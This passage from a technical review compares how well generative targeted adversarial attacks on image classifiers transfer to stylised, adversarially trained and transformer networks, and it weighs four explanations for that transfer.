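| Stylised pictures only | 60.2% | 30.2% | 41.5% | 57.8% |
| Adversarial, l2 limit 0.1 | 74.8% | 45.4% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial, l2 limit 0.5 | 73.2% | 2.0% | 30.9% | 7.6% |
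| Adversarial, l-infinity limit 0.5 | 73.7% | 4.6% | 46.8% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity limit 1 | 72.1% | 0.6% | 16.4% | 1.2% |

The same generators did far better on an ordinary DenseNet-121 (81.6%), so a different architecture with the usual training was easier to attack than the surrogate's own architecture with stylised training.

Stylised pictures keep an object's shape but not its texture, so TTP's low success on the network trained only on them suggests that its patterns consist largely of texture. That network is also 16 points less accurate on ordinary photographs, but this is far too small a drop to explain the loss of transfer. However, the network wasn't trained on any ordinary photographs, so its resistance could come from relying on shape or from having learned from a different kind of picture. Networks trained on both kinds don't help to decide between these explanations,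 since they can still use texture on photographs.

Results for single classes only partly fit the texture explanation. Naseer and colleagues give them for VGG-16 with ordinary and with stylised training:

| Target class | VGG-16, ordinary photographs | VGG-16, stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grey owl | 56.7% | 1.3% |
| Fire truck | 91.5% | 15.2% |
| Parachute | 89.8% | 33.2% |
| Snowmobile | 70.4% | 35.4% |
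| Hippopotamus | 94.9% | 68.7% |
| Goose | 84.1% | 69.6% |

The owl disappears, as does most of the fire truck, while the goose is hardly affected. Texture alone would explain the loss of the owl, which has finely patterned plumage, but the fire truck has a distinctive shape and would be expected to survive. Perhaps the generator's fire truck consists of red panels without a truck's outline. Nobody has checked this class by class.

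Dual-Flow, whose patterns look more like whole objects, does better on the stylised ResNet-50. It reaches 45.9% from Inception-v3 and 59.4% from ResNet-152, compared with 8.9% and 29.8% for CGNC. So the earlier generators seem to have happened to learn texture, and a transferable pattern does not seem to need it.

The results on adversarially trained networks are harder to explain. These networks are nearly as accurate on photographs as an ordinary ResNet-50, which gets 76.2%. They were trained with tiny l-infinity limits, evidently on the 0 to 255 scale, so a limit of 0.5 is one thirty-second of the attacker's budget. Training with that limit reduces TTP's success to 4.6%. If the generator had drawn a faint fire truck that any good classifier could recognise, this network should recognise it too. The result fits the non-robust-features account that Naseer and colleagues draw on, in which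 networks rely on patterns that do predict a class but that tiny perturbations can change.

Doubling the budget to 32 raises success on the same network to 46.8%, so larger perturbations contain features that it recognises. Some of the more robust features may also be shared by more networks, which would explain why a very lightly adversarially trained ResNet-50 tends to be a better surrogate than an ordinary one. The gain depends on the victim, though. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, switching to the adversarially trained surrogate raised the logit attack's success on Inception-v3 from 9.1% to 26.1% but lowered it on VGG-16 from 61.9% to 55.9%.

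These papers use "adversarially trained" for networks that differ greatly in robustness. C-GSP reaches 32% to 40% and Dual-Flow 45% to 56% on adversarially trained Inception networks, but those networks were trained on perturbations built in a single gradient step, which gives much weaker protection. These rates therefore don't contradict TTP's near-zero ones.

### Related architectures and transformers

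Among ordinarily trained networks, architecture affects transfer even within a single family. TTP transfers less well the more the two networks differ in size, whether the source is the larger or the smaller one. With ResNet-152 as the source, it succeeds more often on ResNet-50 than on the small ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 is the weaker network. This would be surprising if every network recognised the same pattern for a class.

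Transformers are the most different victims available, and papers from 2024 and 2025 include a few of them. These are targeted success rates at ε = 16 from the attacks described in earlier sections:

| Attack | Surrogate | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | ResNet-152 | 45.9% (VGG-16) | 35.6% (DeiT-B), 11.8% (ViT-B/16) |
| CGNC | ResNet-152 | 63.4% (VGG-16) | 59.9% (DeiT-B), 19.5% (ViT-B/16) |
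| GAKer, training classes | ResNet-50 | 82.0% (DenseNet-121), 34.3% (Inception-v3) | 50.3% (DeiT), 20.8% (ViT) |
| TTP | ResNet-50 | 79.5% (DenseNet-121), 39.8% (Inception-v3) | 44.6% (Swin) |
| Clean Feature Mixup, every region | ResNet-50 | 93.7% (DenseNet-121), 59.0% (Inception-v3) | 59.3% (Swin) |

Transfer to transformers is clearly possible, and convolutional networks aren't consistently easier to attack than transformers. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, resists about as well as Swin and better than DeiT, while the plain ViT is the outlier.

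DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 have essentially the same architecture but were trained differently. DeiT learned only from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with heavy augmentation, while the most widely used ViT-B/16 first learned from a much larger collection with about 21,000 classes. CGNC reaches the target class three times as often on DeiT-B as on ViT-B/16, so a large part of the resistance that seems to come from the transformer design probably comes from the training. These tests may not have used that version of ViT-B/16, because versions trained only on ImageNet also exist. Attacking both versions would be an easy way to find out.

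Dual-Flow would be the most interesting attack to try on transformers, because convolutional networks recognise its perturbations even without the photograph. Chen and colleagues tested only convolutional victim networks.

### Four explanations

Why would a pattern fitted to one network mean the same class to another? There are at least four possible reasons, and they lead to different expectations:

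| Why the pattern transfers | At a smaller budget | On a victim with other training images | On a victim with another architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of all designs arrive at similar representations of a class | Gradual decline | Little change, if the classes are the same | Little change |
| Networks with the same training images pick up the same regularities | Gradual decline | Large drop | Little change |
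| Networks rely on the same textures | Gradual decline, since faint texture can cover the whole picture | Large drop only if the images make texture useless | Drop if the design relies less on texture |
| The budget is large enough to draw the class visibly | Sharp drop once the drawing fades | Little change | Little change |

The visible drawing is the weakest explanation by itself. Accurate networks with light adversarial training are not fooled by the pattern, and the decline in success at smaller budgets depends on the victim. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, reducing ε from 16 to 12 lowers C-GSP's success on VGG-16 from 61.9% to 53.7%, but on ResNet-152 from 49.6% to 31.0%. If the attack weakened only because the drawing became fainter, the two declines should be more alike. A large budget clearly helps, and generators seem to depend on it more than iterative attacks do, as the tests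 at ε = 8 suggested. But it can't explain why one network recognises a pattern that another with the same accuracy does not.

Yang and colleagues favour the explanation that different classifiers use similar knowledge about a class because they learned from the same data distribution. The pine trees behind the snowmobiles, the stylised ResNet-50 and the gap between DeiT and ViT all fit this explanation. The individual photographs can't matter very much, though, since FDA lost only a fifth of its success when the surrogate and the victim shared most classes but no photographs. Training on the same kind of photographs, sorted into the same classes, fits the evidence better. Success on birds, aircraft and cars, where neither the photographs nor the classes were shared, was much lower but well above zero.

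Face recognition offers a looser test of the same point. Yang and colleagues trained their generator to make face networks accept other people as a chosen person, using one network (ArcFace) as the surrogate. The attack succeeded 52% to 84% of the time on four other face networks, against 17% to 35% for the momentum attack. Presumably none of the networks had learned the chosen person as a class, so they must respond alike to facial features more generally. However, making two faces match is much easier than forcing one label out of 1,000. The result also doesn't rule out shared training data as the explanation, because face networks often learn from the same few public collections.

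The effects of texture and training data are hard to separate, because the stylised pictures change both at once. A cleaner experiment would compare networks that were all trained on ordinary photographs but rely on shape to different degrees. The usual way to measure this reliance is to show a network pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and count how often it gives each label. If texture is the main cause, TTP's success should fall steadily as the share of shape-based answers rises, and Dual-Flow's should fall less.

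The remaining explanation is that networks of all designs share some representations of a class. The best evidence is that six unseen networks recognised Dual-Flow's perturbations when shown them without a photograph. Not all accurate classifiers can share these representations, since a ResNet-50 with slightly different training doesn't respond to patterns that a DenseNet-121 recognises. At ε = 10, patterns from ResNet-152 worked on VGG-16, but patterns from VGG-16 didn't work on ResNet-152, so one network may respond to many of another's class features without the reverse being true. A pattern that many networks recognise may therefore contain only the features of the class that those networks share.
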